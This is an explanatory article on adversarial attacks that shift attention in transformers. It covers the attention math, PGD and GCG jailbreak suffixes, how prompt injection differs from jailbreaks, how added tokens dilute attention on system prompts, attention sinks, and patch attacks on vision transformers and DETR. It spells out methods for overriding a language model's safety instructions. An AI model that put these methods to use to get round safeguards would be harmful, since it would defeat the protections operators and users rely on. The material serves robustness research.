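# Adversarial manipulation of attention in transformers

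## Attention weights and the attacker's access to them

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors and uses an operation called attention to move information between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now standard for language models and common for image models. For each position, attention computes a set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Each weight is the share of that position's attention that goes to one position in the sequence.

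Adversarial manipulation of attention means altering an input so that attention shifts to positions an attacker has chosen, usually to change the model's output. The alteration may be a patch pasted into a photograph, faint pixel noise or a few extra words in a prompt. A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, while attention weights are values it computes afresh for every input. The attacker reads the model's weights but changes only the input.

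### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each one. Images have to be divided differently because attention compares every position with every other, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divided the image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and fed the vectors to an almost unmodified transformer. An image of height H and width W with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² positions, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) adds a class token, an extra position that corresponds to no part of the image. The classifier uses only this token's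 final state, so a patch can influence the label only through information that attention carries to the class token, either directly or through other patches.

The computation takes place in attention heads, parallel units that each have their own learned matrices. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three of these matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j and divides by the square root of the key dimension d. The result is the attention logit, and the softmax function turns a row of logits into attention weights:

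$$b_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{b_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value and o is the head's output for position i. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. If a position has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last logit from 0 to 3 gives that token a weight of 0.67 and cuts the first token's weight to 0.24, although the first token's logit is still 2.

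Dividing by √d keeps the logits from growing with the dimension. Vaswani and colleagues added it because large logits push softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, which hampers training. Small gradients also hamper attackers, who search with the same gradients.

Language models that generate text also apply a mask that sets the logit to minus infinity wherever a position would attend to a later one, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Words an attacker appends to a prompt therefore cannot change the vectors of the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the beginning. They can only draw attention away from those instructions in later tokens, including the model's answer. A ViT has no such mask, so a single altered patch can affect every other patch from the first layer on.

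Transformers stack many layers, most of which pair a set of heads with a feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. The smallest ViT that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads and the largest has 32 layers of 16, so one image produces 144 or 512 tables of attention weights. Each layer adds its output to a running vector sum at every position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They show that the heads in a layer contribute to it independently. A manipulated head therefore adds one term to a long sum, and other heads may outweigh it. But later layers compute their queries, keys and values from the altered stream, so an early shift can spread.

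### Where a head reads and what it reads

A perturbation can change a head's output in two ways. It can change the attention weights, which determine where the head reads, or the values, which determine what the head reads there. Write f(x) for the value vector of a token after the head's output matrix has mapped it back into the residual stream. The head then adds the sum of α·f(x) over all tokens, and a perturbation changes that sum by

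$$\sum_j \big(\Delta\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) + \alpha_{ij}\, \Delta f(x_j) + \Delta\alpha_{ij}\, \Delta f(x_j)\big)$$

The first term comes from changing the attention weights while the content stays fixed, the second from changing the content while the weights stay fixed, and the third from both changes together. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two parts are mathematically separable, since the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. In practice, an attacker can rarely change one part without the other, because the key and value of a patch come from the same vector, and altering the patch changes both. But the attacker controls the loss function, the quantity to be raised or lowered in the search, and can choose one that targets one part more than the other.

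The distinction also limits what an attention map can prove. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of transformed value vectors in BERT, an early language model, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the boundary between passages, received large attention weights but contributed little to the heads' outputs because its transformed value vectors were short. Across those tokens, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two factors largely cancelled. A small attention weight can also contribute more than a large one. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

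An attention map with 90% of the attention on an adversarial patch does not by itself show that the patch dominates the output, because the patch's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. The map is still suggestive, since an attacker who shapes the patch also shapes that vector and has no reason to keep it short.

### The white-box threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Attacks on attention require somewhat less, because the attacker only needs to run the model, read its intermediate outputs and compute gradients through it, and having the model's weights is enough for all three. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers.

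White-box access is a strong assumption. The main reason to study it, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that it tests a system and any proposed defence against the worst case. Attackers can also get this access easily for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some attacks built on an open model also work on closed ones, so an attacker does not always need white-box access to the final target. Research on multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text, tends to assume weaker attackers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 involve black-box access, 16 involve white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed.

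The attacks differ in what the attacker can alter. A visible patch replaces a small region of the image with arbitrary colours. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) used patches covering as little as 0.5% of the image, fixed their location in advance and made no attempt to hide them. Such attacks can also work on physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which stickers on road signs caused a classifier to misread the signs.

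Pixel noise spreads over the whole image, but no pixel may change by more than a small limit ε. This limit is usually written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the difference between the altered and original images. A small enough ε keeps the change hard to see. In text, the attacker typically adds tokens, often as a suffix to an unchanged request. A reader would notice them at once, but the attacker must choose each added token from the vocabulary and can't use values between entries.

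### Searching pixels and searching tokens

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search for images. Starting from a random point within the allowed range, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, and then projects the image back into the allowed set, which means clipping any pixel that has strayed past the limit:

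$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Here η is the step size and Π the projection. The loss L is normally the classifier's training loss on the correct label, which the attacker increases. To get a particular output, the attacker instead decreases a loss on that output. The same update applies to patches, with the full colour range as the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture covers only the search on a given loss, so a different loss might still serve the attacker better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard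 benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them in small steps. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG represents each suffix token as a vector with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. The gradient gives a rough, linear estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. GCG collects the most promising replacements at every suffix position, runs the model on a random sample of them to get their exact losses, keeps the best swap and repeats. The earlier AutoPrompt method fixed one position in advance at each step. Considering all positions instead raised the number of cases in which the open model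 Vicuna-7B produced the exact target string from 25 of 100 with AutoPrompt to 88 with GCG.

GCG minimizes an output-likelihood loss, −log p(y | x), where x is the whole prompt and y is a short affirmative opening that restates the request. Zou and colleagues chose an opening rather than a complete answer because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the output tokens and has no attention term, so gradients reach the suffix through whichever internal path is steepest.

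### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

In the GCG experiments, the attacker is the user, who aims for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides an instruction in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping it will override the user's request. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and their broader term also covers users who attack through their own prompts. The difference matters for attention because the attacker chiefly wants the system prompt to lose influence in a jailbreak and the user's instruction to lose influence in an injection.

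Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. For an image classifier, the judge is the correct label. For generated text, researchers have to choose a judge, and their choice can change the measured rate. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain GCG had an average success rate across seven language models of 74.1% when judged by a search for refusal phrases and 64.3% when judged by GPT-4. Success rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used comparable judges.

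### Attention in the loss, or only in the choice of location

Two families of attack use attention and have easily confused names. An attention-targeting attack includes the attention weights or logits in its loss function, so the search favours perturbations that change them. Lovisotto and colleagues do this for image patches by raising the logits between queries across the image and the patch's key. Wang and colleagues do it for text by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention on the suffix. An attention-guided attack uses attention only to choose where to perturb the input, then optimises a different objective.

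The Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack, introduced by Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, uses attention to choose the order in which it perturbs regions of an image. It has one open model caption the original image, records which regions the caption draws on most, and orders them from the strongest hotspot outward. The optimisation itself contains no attention term. It changes the image, keeping each pixel within the usual limit, so that its embeddings (summary vectors) in a set of open image-text models become more similar to those of a target text. The attack was then tested on 14 other models as black boxes. On Gemini 3 Pro it succeeded on 35% of images, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna the figures were 12% and 9%.

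It is less clear how much of this is due to attention. With the same schedule on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 49% of the time on high-attention regions, 47.2% on random regions and 46.2% on low-attention regions. If those runs used all 1,000 of the study's images, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between high-attention and random regions is weak evidence on its own. The ranking was the same on Qwen3.8 27B, at 47%, 45% and 43%. The order of the updates seems to matter more than the choice of regions. With the hotspots and the number of updates held fixed, the proposed order averaged a 49% success rate across four models, compared with 41% for a random order and 40% for the reverse.

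This attack shifts attention even though its loss does not target attention. Kwak and colleagues found that attention moves away from the first hotspot, and that this can also happen when the perturbed regions are random. Plain GCG has a similar side effect. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, Wang and colleagues saw attention on the suffix rise throughout the search. A shift in attention after a successful attack can therefore occur whether or not the loss targeted attention.

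## Why a few tokens can take most of a head's attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so any weight that new tokens receive reduces the total weight on the existing tokens. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a handful of tokens with high logits can outweigh hundreds with ordinary ones. Whether an attacker can produce such high logits depends on the geometry of the model's learned queries and keys.

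### The competition formula

Take one query in one head, with logit b_j for each token j already in the input, and write Z_orig for the sum of the exponentiated logits. An attacker adds tokens whose exponentiated logits sum to Z_adv. If the old logits stay fixed, only the denominator of the softmax changes:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{e^{b_j}}{Z_{\text{orig}} + Z_{\text{adv}}} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{orig}}}{Z_{\text{orig}} + Z_{\text{adv}}}$$

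Adding tokens multiplies every old token's attention weight by the same factor, so the total attention on any group of old tokens, such as the system prompt, shrinks by that factor too. Srivastava and Panda (2026) prove this in *Attention Is Where You Attack* and call it Simplex Competition. A simplex is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Because exponentials are positive, the factor is always below 1, and even an irrelevant added token takes a little attention.

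Suppose the input has 100 tokens, all with logit 0. Each exponentiates to 1, so Z_orig is 100 and each token has a weight of 0.01. Five added tokens with logit z contribute 5e^z to the sum, which is about 300 when z is 4.1. The added tokens then take 300/400, or 75%, of the attention, and a group of original tokens that held 8% drops to 2%. If the added tokens had logit 0 instead, they would take less than 5%, and the group would keep 7.6%.

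The logit a token needs to take a given share of a head's attention grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated logits. If the other tokens all have logit 0, one token added to a context of 100 needs a logit of about 5.7 to take 75% of the attention. Five tokens added to a context of 10,000 need about 8.7 each to take 75% together. An adversarial image patch replaces a position instead of adding one, so that position's old term drops out of the sum. If the other 196 positions of a small ViT have logit 0, one patch takes 75% at a logit of about 6.4.

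Many weak tokens can take as much attention as a few strong ones, since 300 tokens with logit 0 also make Z_adv equal to 300. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution without an attacker, in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that looks for the relevant document among those in its input. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, although this signal weakened too. Scaling the logits up with the logarithm of the number of documents helped, because it widens the gap between the relevant document and the rest. It would also widen the gap between an attacker's high-logit tokens and the rest.

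### What happens when the old logits move

In a real model, adding tokens also changes the old logits. Srivastava and Panda's attack places its tokens between the system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt's keys and values don't change, but the request and the answer can attend to the added tokens, so the queries and keys of the request and answer change from the second layer on. The added tokens also move everything after them further from the system prompt. This affects logits in the many models that use rotary position encoding, where a logit depends on the distance between query and key as well as on their content.

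A published example from Mistral-7B, an open language model, shows the effect. Before the attack, one head places 0.74 of its attention on the system prompt and 0.26 on the rest of the input. The attacker then adds five tokens, which take 0.74 of the head's attention, and the system prompt's share falls to 0.10. The formula multiplies each original share by the 0.26 that the new tokens leave, so the system prompt should have kept about 0.19 and the rest of the input about 0.07, but the published figures leave 0.16 for the rest of the input.

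If the logits are fixed, adding tokens cannot change the ratio of attention between two groups of existing tokens at a given query position. Here the ratio of the system prompt to the rest fell from about 2.8 to 0.6, a relative logit shift of about 1.5. Averaging could account for some of this, because the mass on the system prompt is a mean over all output positions. Srivastava and Panda extend the formula to such means by multiplying the mean mass by the mean factor, which is exact only if the mass and the factor are uncorrelated across positions. But the model refuses in one run and complies in the other, so the output tokens differ and their queries must differ too. The added tokens therefore changed the other logits, at least partly by changing the answer.

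### Three conditions that let one key attract most queries

To dominate a head's attention at most positions, an attacker needs a key that matches nearly all the queries. Lovisotto and colleagues tested when this is possible using synthetic data. They drew token vectors at random, with mean μ and variance 1 in each of d coordinates, and multiplied each vector by −w to get its query and by w to get its key. The attacker could change only one token, by at most ε per coordinate, and succeeded if that token received an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries.

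The smallest successful ε fell as each of three quantities grew: the weight scale w, the dimension d, and the distance of the mean μ from zero. The algebra shows why. For positive μ, the attacker subtracts ε from every coordinate of the token, which changes its logit for query i by

$$\Delta b_i = \frac{w^2 \varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{d} x_{im} \approx w^2 \varepsilon\, \mu \sqrt{d}$$

With w = 1, μ = 1 and d = 64, a change of 1 per coordinate raises the logit by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across queries. Doubling w quadruples the gain. If μ is 0, the average gain is 0, and the same change raises the logit for about half the queries and lowers it for the rest.

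The mean μ matters because it separates queries and keys into two clusters. In each coordinate, the queries centre on −wμ and the keys on wμ, both with a spread of w, where w is the weight scale. The centres are therefore 2μ spreads apart, whatever the value of w. When the clusters are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key that way raises its attention scores with all of them. If the clusters overlap, moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others.

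Lovisotto and colleagues report that trained image transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their heads have many dimensions by design. The normalisation layer before attention usually applies a learned shift, so its outputs are not centred on zero, and separate biases in the query and key projections can also push the clusters apart. To check the weight scale, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the product of the query and key matrices. This value is the most that the product can stretch a vector. They compared untrained models with trained versions of ViT-B, DeiT-B (the same architecture with a different training recipe) and DETR, an object detector with a transformer encoder.

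| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, untrained | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR encoder, untrained | DETR encoder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

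Training raised the largest singular value in every layer, by a factor of between 4 and about 220. This shows that large logits are possible, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can produce them. The synthetic weights stretch every direction equally, while the largest singular value describes a single direction, which a patch may not be able to reach. The synthetic attacker also changes the token vector directly, whereas a real one can only change pixels. DeiT-B has larger values than ViT-B in all six layers, yet adversarial patches fool it less often, so the singular value alone does not predict how vulnerable a model is.

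### Attention sinks

Most language models already contain one key that matches nearly every query. It usually belongs to the first token, which receives a great deal of attention despite carrying little content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that, outside the two bottom layers, more than half of the 4,096th token's attention often went to the first token. If the other 4,095 tokens share one logit, the first token needs a logit about 8.3 higher to receive half the attention, so trained models do produce gaps as large as those in the worked examples. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists sinks in vision transformers and multimodal models.

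The usual explanation is that a head has to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. If the attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this. The paper counts the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Mistral-7B, 97% of heads did so on natural text and 75% on random tokens, which suggests that the meaning of the text is not the main cause. In small models trained for comparison, replacing softmax with sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1 cut the share of heads with sinks from 18% to 0.4%. When the sigmoid weights were normalised to sum to 1, the share was 30%. The requirement to sum to 1 therefore matters more than softmax's exponential.

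*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for a task in which the model must respond only at a trigger token. Softmax models that solve the task must attend strongly to a sink from every other position, while models with ReLU attention can solve it without a sink because their attention weights can all be zero. The proof covers only that task, and other factors may also contribute to sinks in large models.

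The geometry resembles the separated clusters in the synthetic experiment. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) plots queries and keys from several models, and in these plots the queries cluster near the first token's key while the other keys lie far away. An attacker who moved another key towards the first token's key would therefore bring it closer to most of the queries at once. Neither study tested attacks, so this is a prediction from the geometry.

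A sink also makes it harder for added tokens to take attention, because it adds a large term to Z_orig. If the sink holds half the attention before the tokens are added, they need logits about 0.7 higher than they would without it to take the same share, or about 2.3 higher if it holds 90%.

Displacing a sink can also strengthen the head's output. Fu and colleagues show that, because the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is roughly (1 − α_sink) times what it would be without the sink, where α_sink is the sink's share of the attention. The sink therefore acts as a gate on the head. If it holds 90% of the attention, the gate's value is 0.1. If added tokens then take 75% of the attention, the sink's share falls to 22.5% and the gate's value rises to 0.775. The head, which had contributed little, now contributes strongly, and almost all of its output comes from the attacker's tokens.

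In the Mistral example, Srivastava and Panda count the first position, where the sink usually is, as part of the system prompt. Some of the 0.74 may therefore be attention to the sink rather than to the safety instructions.

### Sink terms and gates in recent models

Some recent models give heads another way to contribute nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of each head, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same device. With a learned sink logit s, the weights become

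$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{b_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_m e^{b_m}}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains the term as a virtual key that absorbs attention but adds nothing to the weighted sum of values. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1. *Heads of Security* (2026), which trains additional gates as a defence, notes that gpt-oss does not rescale these weights.

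The sink term adds a fixed amount, e^s, to the softmax denominator, so an attacker's tokens take a smaller share of the attention. Adding them multiplies the attention on old tokens by (Z_orig + e^s)/(Z_orig + e^s + Z_adv). If e^s is 100 in the worked example, the old tokens start with half the attention, and five added tokens with a logit of 4.1 take 60% instead of 75%. Raising their logit to 4.8 brings their share back to 75%. The sink term also leaves the ratio of attention between added and old tokens unchanged, which may be why Gollapudi and colleagues found that a sink term that grew with the context barely helped against dilution.

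The sink term doesn't block tokens with high logits either. Fu and colleagues rewrite its effect as a gate equal to the sigmoid of ln Z − s, where Z is the sum over real tokens, so the gate opens further as any token's logit rises. In the example, the attacker's tokens raise it from 0.5 to 0.8.

Gated attention keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output by a separate value between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute this gate from the state x_i at the query position:

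$$o'_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The figure was 30.1% when all heads shared a gate, 36.4% when the gate did not depend on the input, and 45.1% when the gate could not fall below 0.5. Removing the sink apparently requires a separate gate for each head that can shut the head off for particular queries.

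The gate comes after the softmax, so the competition formula still applies and five strong tokens still take 75% of the attention weight. But the gate changes how much of their contribution reaches the residual stream. A high logit alone does not open the gate, because the gate depends on the query position's state and not on the keys. An attacker who has already altered that state in earlier layers may still be able to open it. The loss of the sink also removes a large term from Z_orig. If the other logits stayed the same, a fall in the sink's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% would lower the logit an attacker needs by about 0.6. However, the gated and ungated models were trained separately, so their other logits probably differ.

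These designs remove the sink in some models but not all. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which amounts to a fixed sink logit of 0, cut the first token's share of attention in GPT-2 from 46% to 4%. Fu and colleagues saw no sink on the first token in models with a learned sink term. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter pilot model in which the learned term absorbed much of the attention in some heads without fully removing the sink on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows attention on the first token rising and falling from layer to layer in gpt-oss-20b. Results for gating are also mixed. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce its effect in models of about one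 million parameters, which may be too small.

Other changes affect which tokens compete and how high their logits can go. Half the layers in gpt-oss attend only within a window of 128 tokens, so more distant tokens get no direct weight there, whether they come from an attacker or the system prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* compresses groups of tokens into single entries, and in some layers each query attends only to a few selected entries and the most recent tokens. An attacker's older tokens can then compete only as part of a compressed entry, and in those layers only if that entry is selected. *DeepSeek-V4* also normalises queries and keys just before attention to prevent exploding logits. If the learned scales are 1, this caps a logit at √d, or about 11.3 for a head with 128 dimensions. The cap limits how much large projection weights can raise a logit, but it is well above the 4.1 in the worked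 example.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, goes further by replacing softmax in most of its layers. Rizwan and colleagues count 69 layers that use a linear mechanism with a fixed-size memory instead, and 24 that use gated softmax attention. The competition formula applies only to the gated softmax layers.

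## Attention losses for image patches in vision transformers

In a trained vision transformer, one patch can draw most of a head's attention, but an ordinary gradient attack makes little use of this. PGD follows the gradient of the classification loss, which in most layers flows mainly through the values rather than the attention weights. In 2022 researchers began adding attention terms to the loss, first for patches on image classifiers and later for attacks on object detectors and general-purpose image encoders.

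### Why ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights

A self-attention head's output is A(X)XW_V, where X holds the token vectors, A(X) the attention weights and W_V the value matrix. Because X appears twice, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_X\big(A(X)\,X\,W_V\big) = \big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,\mathbf{1}\big]\,W_V$$

Here **1** is a matrix of ones. The first term runs through the attention weights and the second through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the median ratio of the first to the second over tokens and heads. Averaged over 100 images, it was between 0.027 and 0.080 in the first eight layers of six ViT and DeiT models. The first term is therefore typically about 20 times smaller, and PGD behaves almost as if the weights were constants. The ratio rises to between 0.10 and 0.47 in the last layer, but a gradient must pass through all the earlier layers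 to reach the pixels.

The derivative for a single patch helps to explain what a different loss could change. For a patch at position p and a query at another position i,

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_p} = \alpha_{ip}\Big(W_V + (v_p - o_i)\,\frac{\partial b_{ip}}{\partial x_p}\Big)$$

Both parts of the gradient contain the factor α, so a query that gives the patch 0.5% of its attention passes back very little gradient. The part through the weights also vanishes when the patch already has nearly all the attention, because the head's output o is then almost equal to the patch's value v. The derivative of the logit b has no such factor, so a loss on the logits can affect queries that give the patch almost no attention.

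Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that models with smaller ratios are harder to fool, which would help explain why DeiT resists patches better than ViT. The evidence is uneven because DeiT-B has the smaller ratio in the last layer (0.104, against 0.249 for ViT-B) but the larger ratio in the two layers before it.

### Attention-Fool's loss on the logits

Attention-Fool is the family of losses that Lovisotto and colleagues designed in response. For head h in layer l, the loss is the average logit that the n queries give to the patch's key:

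$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} b^{hl}_{ip}$$

The attacker uses PGD on the patch's pixels to raise this quantity together with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. It is hard to know in advance which head to target, and a plain average over heads might reward many small shifts that capture none of them. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore combine all heads in all layers with a smooth maximum:

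$$L_{kq} = \log \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e^{L^{hl}}$$

The gradient of this expression weights each head in proportion to the exponential of its loss, so the heads in which the patch already attracts the most attention contribute most to the update.

Heads also differ in the typical size of their queries and keys. To make their losses comparable, the attack first divides the queries and keys in each head by their average length. Without this step, adding the attention loss ruined the attack, leaving ViT-B with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under cross-entropy alone. The smooth maximum mattered less. A plain average did equally well on ViT-B and slightly better on DeiT-B, while a hard maximum, which targets only the leading head, left 45.5% and 58.5% accuracy on the two models.

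A second version of the loss uses only the class token's query instead of averaging over queries. The patch affects the label most directly through the class token's attention.

### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues tested these losses on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They placed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one token, in the top left corner of each image. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of the 384-pixel images that two of the models take. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still labelled correctly. All the attacks shown use PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps.

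| Loss | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| Cross-entropy and attention of all queries | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| Cross-entropy and attention of the class token | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

The clearest gain is on ViT-B-384, where the class-token loss cut accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. On DeiT-B, the loss over all queries made the attack weaker. The gains of one or two points on DeiT-B-384 are too small to mean much with 1,000 images. When the patch was in the centre of the image, both attention losses did worse on that model than cross-entropy alone.

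Better optimisation can strengthen an attack as much as a loss that targets attention. Without momentum, cross-entropy left ViT-B-384 with 31.2% accuracy. Adding momentum lowered this to 13.2%, and adding the class-token loss instead lowered it to 13.0%. Some of the robustness that earlier tests found in vision transformers was therefore due to weak optimisation, as well as to a loss that neglected attention.

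The advantage nearly disappears when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. With momentum, the class-token loss changed the success rate from 23.8% to 22.4% on ViT-B-384 and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that these targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses, because they minimise cross-entropy, which cannot fall below zero, while untargeted attacks maximise it without an upper limit.

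These scores are from 2022, on classifiers that were already a year or more old, so they are weak evidence of how robust current models are. The diagnosis of the gradient remains more relevant, and later attacks still build on it.

### Patch-Fool's loss after the softmax

At about the same time, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a loss on the attention weights instead of the logits. For each layer, the loss adds up the weights that the attacked patch receives from every query in every head. Patch-Fool also attacks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer on the clean image, so it is both attention-guided and attention-targeting.

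The gradient of a loss on the attention weights passes through the softmax. The derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own logit is α(1 − α), which is at most 0.25. If 197 tokens share the attention equally, α is about 0.005, and so is the derivative. The gradient is therefore very small for queries that pay the patch little attention, which are the ones the attacker still has to redirect to it.

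Simply adding this loss to cross-entropy weakened the attack. On 2,500 ImageNet images with one altered patch each, cross-entropy alone reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 22.12%, while the sum of the two losses left it at 63.46%. Fu and colleagues then removed from each layer's attention gradient any component that opposed the cross-entropy gradient. This brought accuracy down to 18.95%, about 3 points lower than with cross-entropy alone. Choosing the patch location by attention instead of at random lowered accuracy by a similar amount, since cross-entropy alone left it at 24.76% with a random location.

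Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two losses using the same optimiser and a patch fixed in the corner. With Patch-Fool's loss, ViT-B-384 kept 47.8% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 52.9%, a far weaker attack than with cross-entropy alone. They attribute this to the softmax. But Fu and colleagues reduced DeiT-B to 18.95% with their own optimiser and choice of location, so the softmax can't be the only reason.

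Both groups also compared transformers with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older design that combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer. Which design was more robust depended on the kind of perturbation. When Fu and colleagues changed the colour values in one patch by at most 8 on a 255-step scale, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size, kept 51.16%. With no limit on the change, DeiT-S fell to 6.25% and ResNet-50 to 24.00%. Lovisotto and colleagues found that moving the patch from the corner to the centre cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1% but had little effect on most of the transformers.

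### Capturing one token in an object detector

The object detector DETR has a CNN as its first stage, or backbone. Each cell of the CNN's feature map becomes a token for a transformer encoder, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to find objects. Lovisotto and colleagues chose one of these tokens, out of at least 625, and raised its attention logits for all queries in the first encoder layer. The output loss pushed every detection towards "background", so that the detector would miss objects. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for placing boxes and naming objects correctly, and left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch to exclude purely local effects.

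The table shows mAP on 100 images with a 64-by-64-pixel patch, which covers less than 0.64% of the image.

| DETR backbone | No attack | Output loss | Output and attention loss | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
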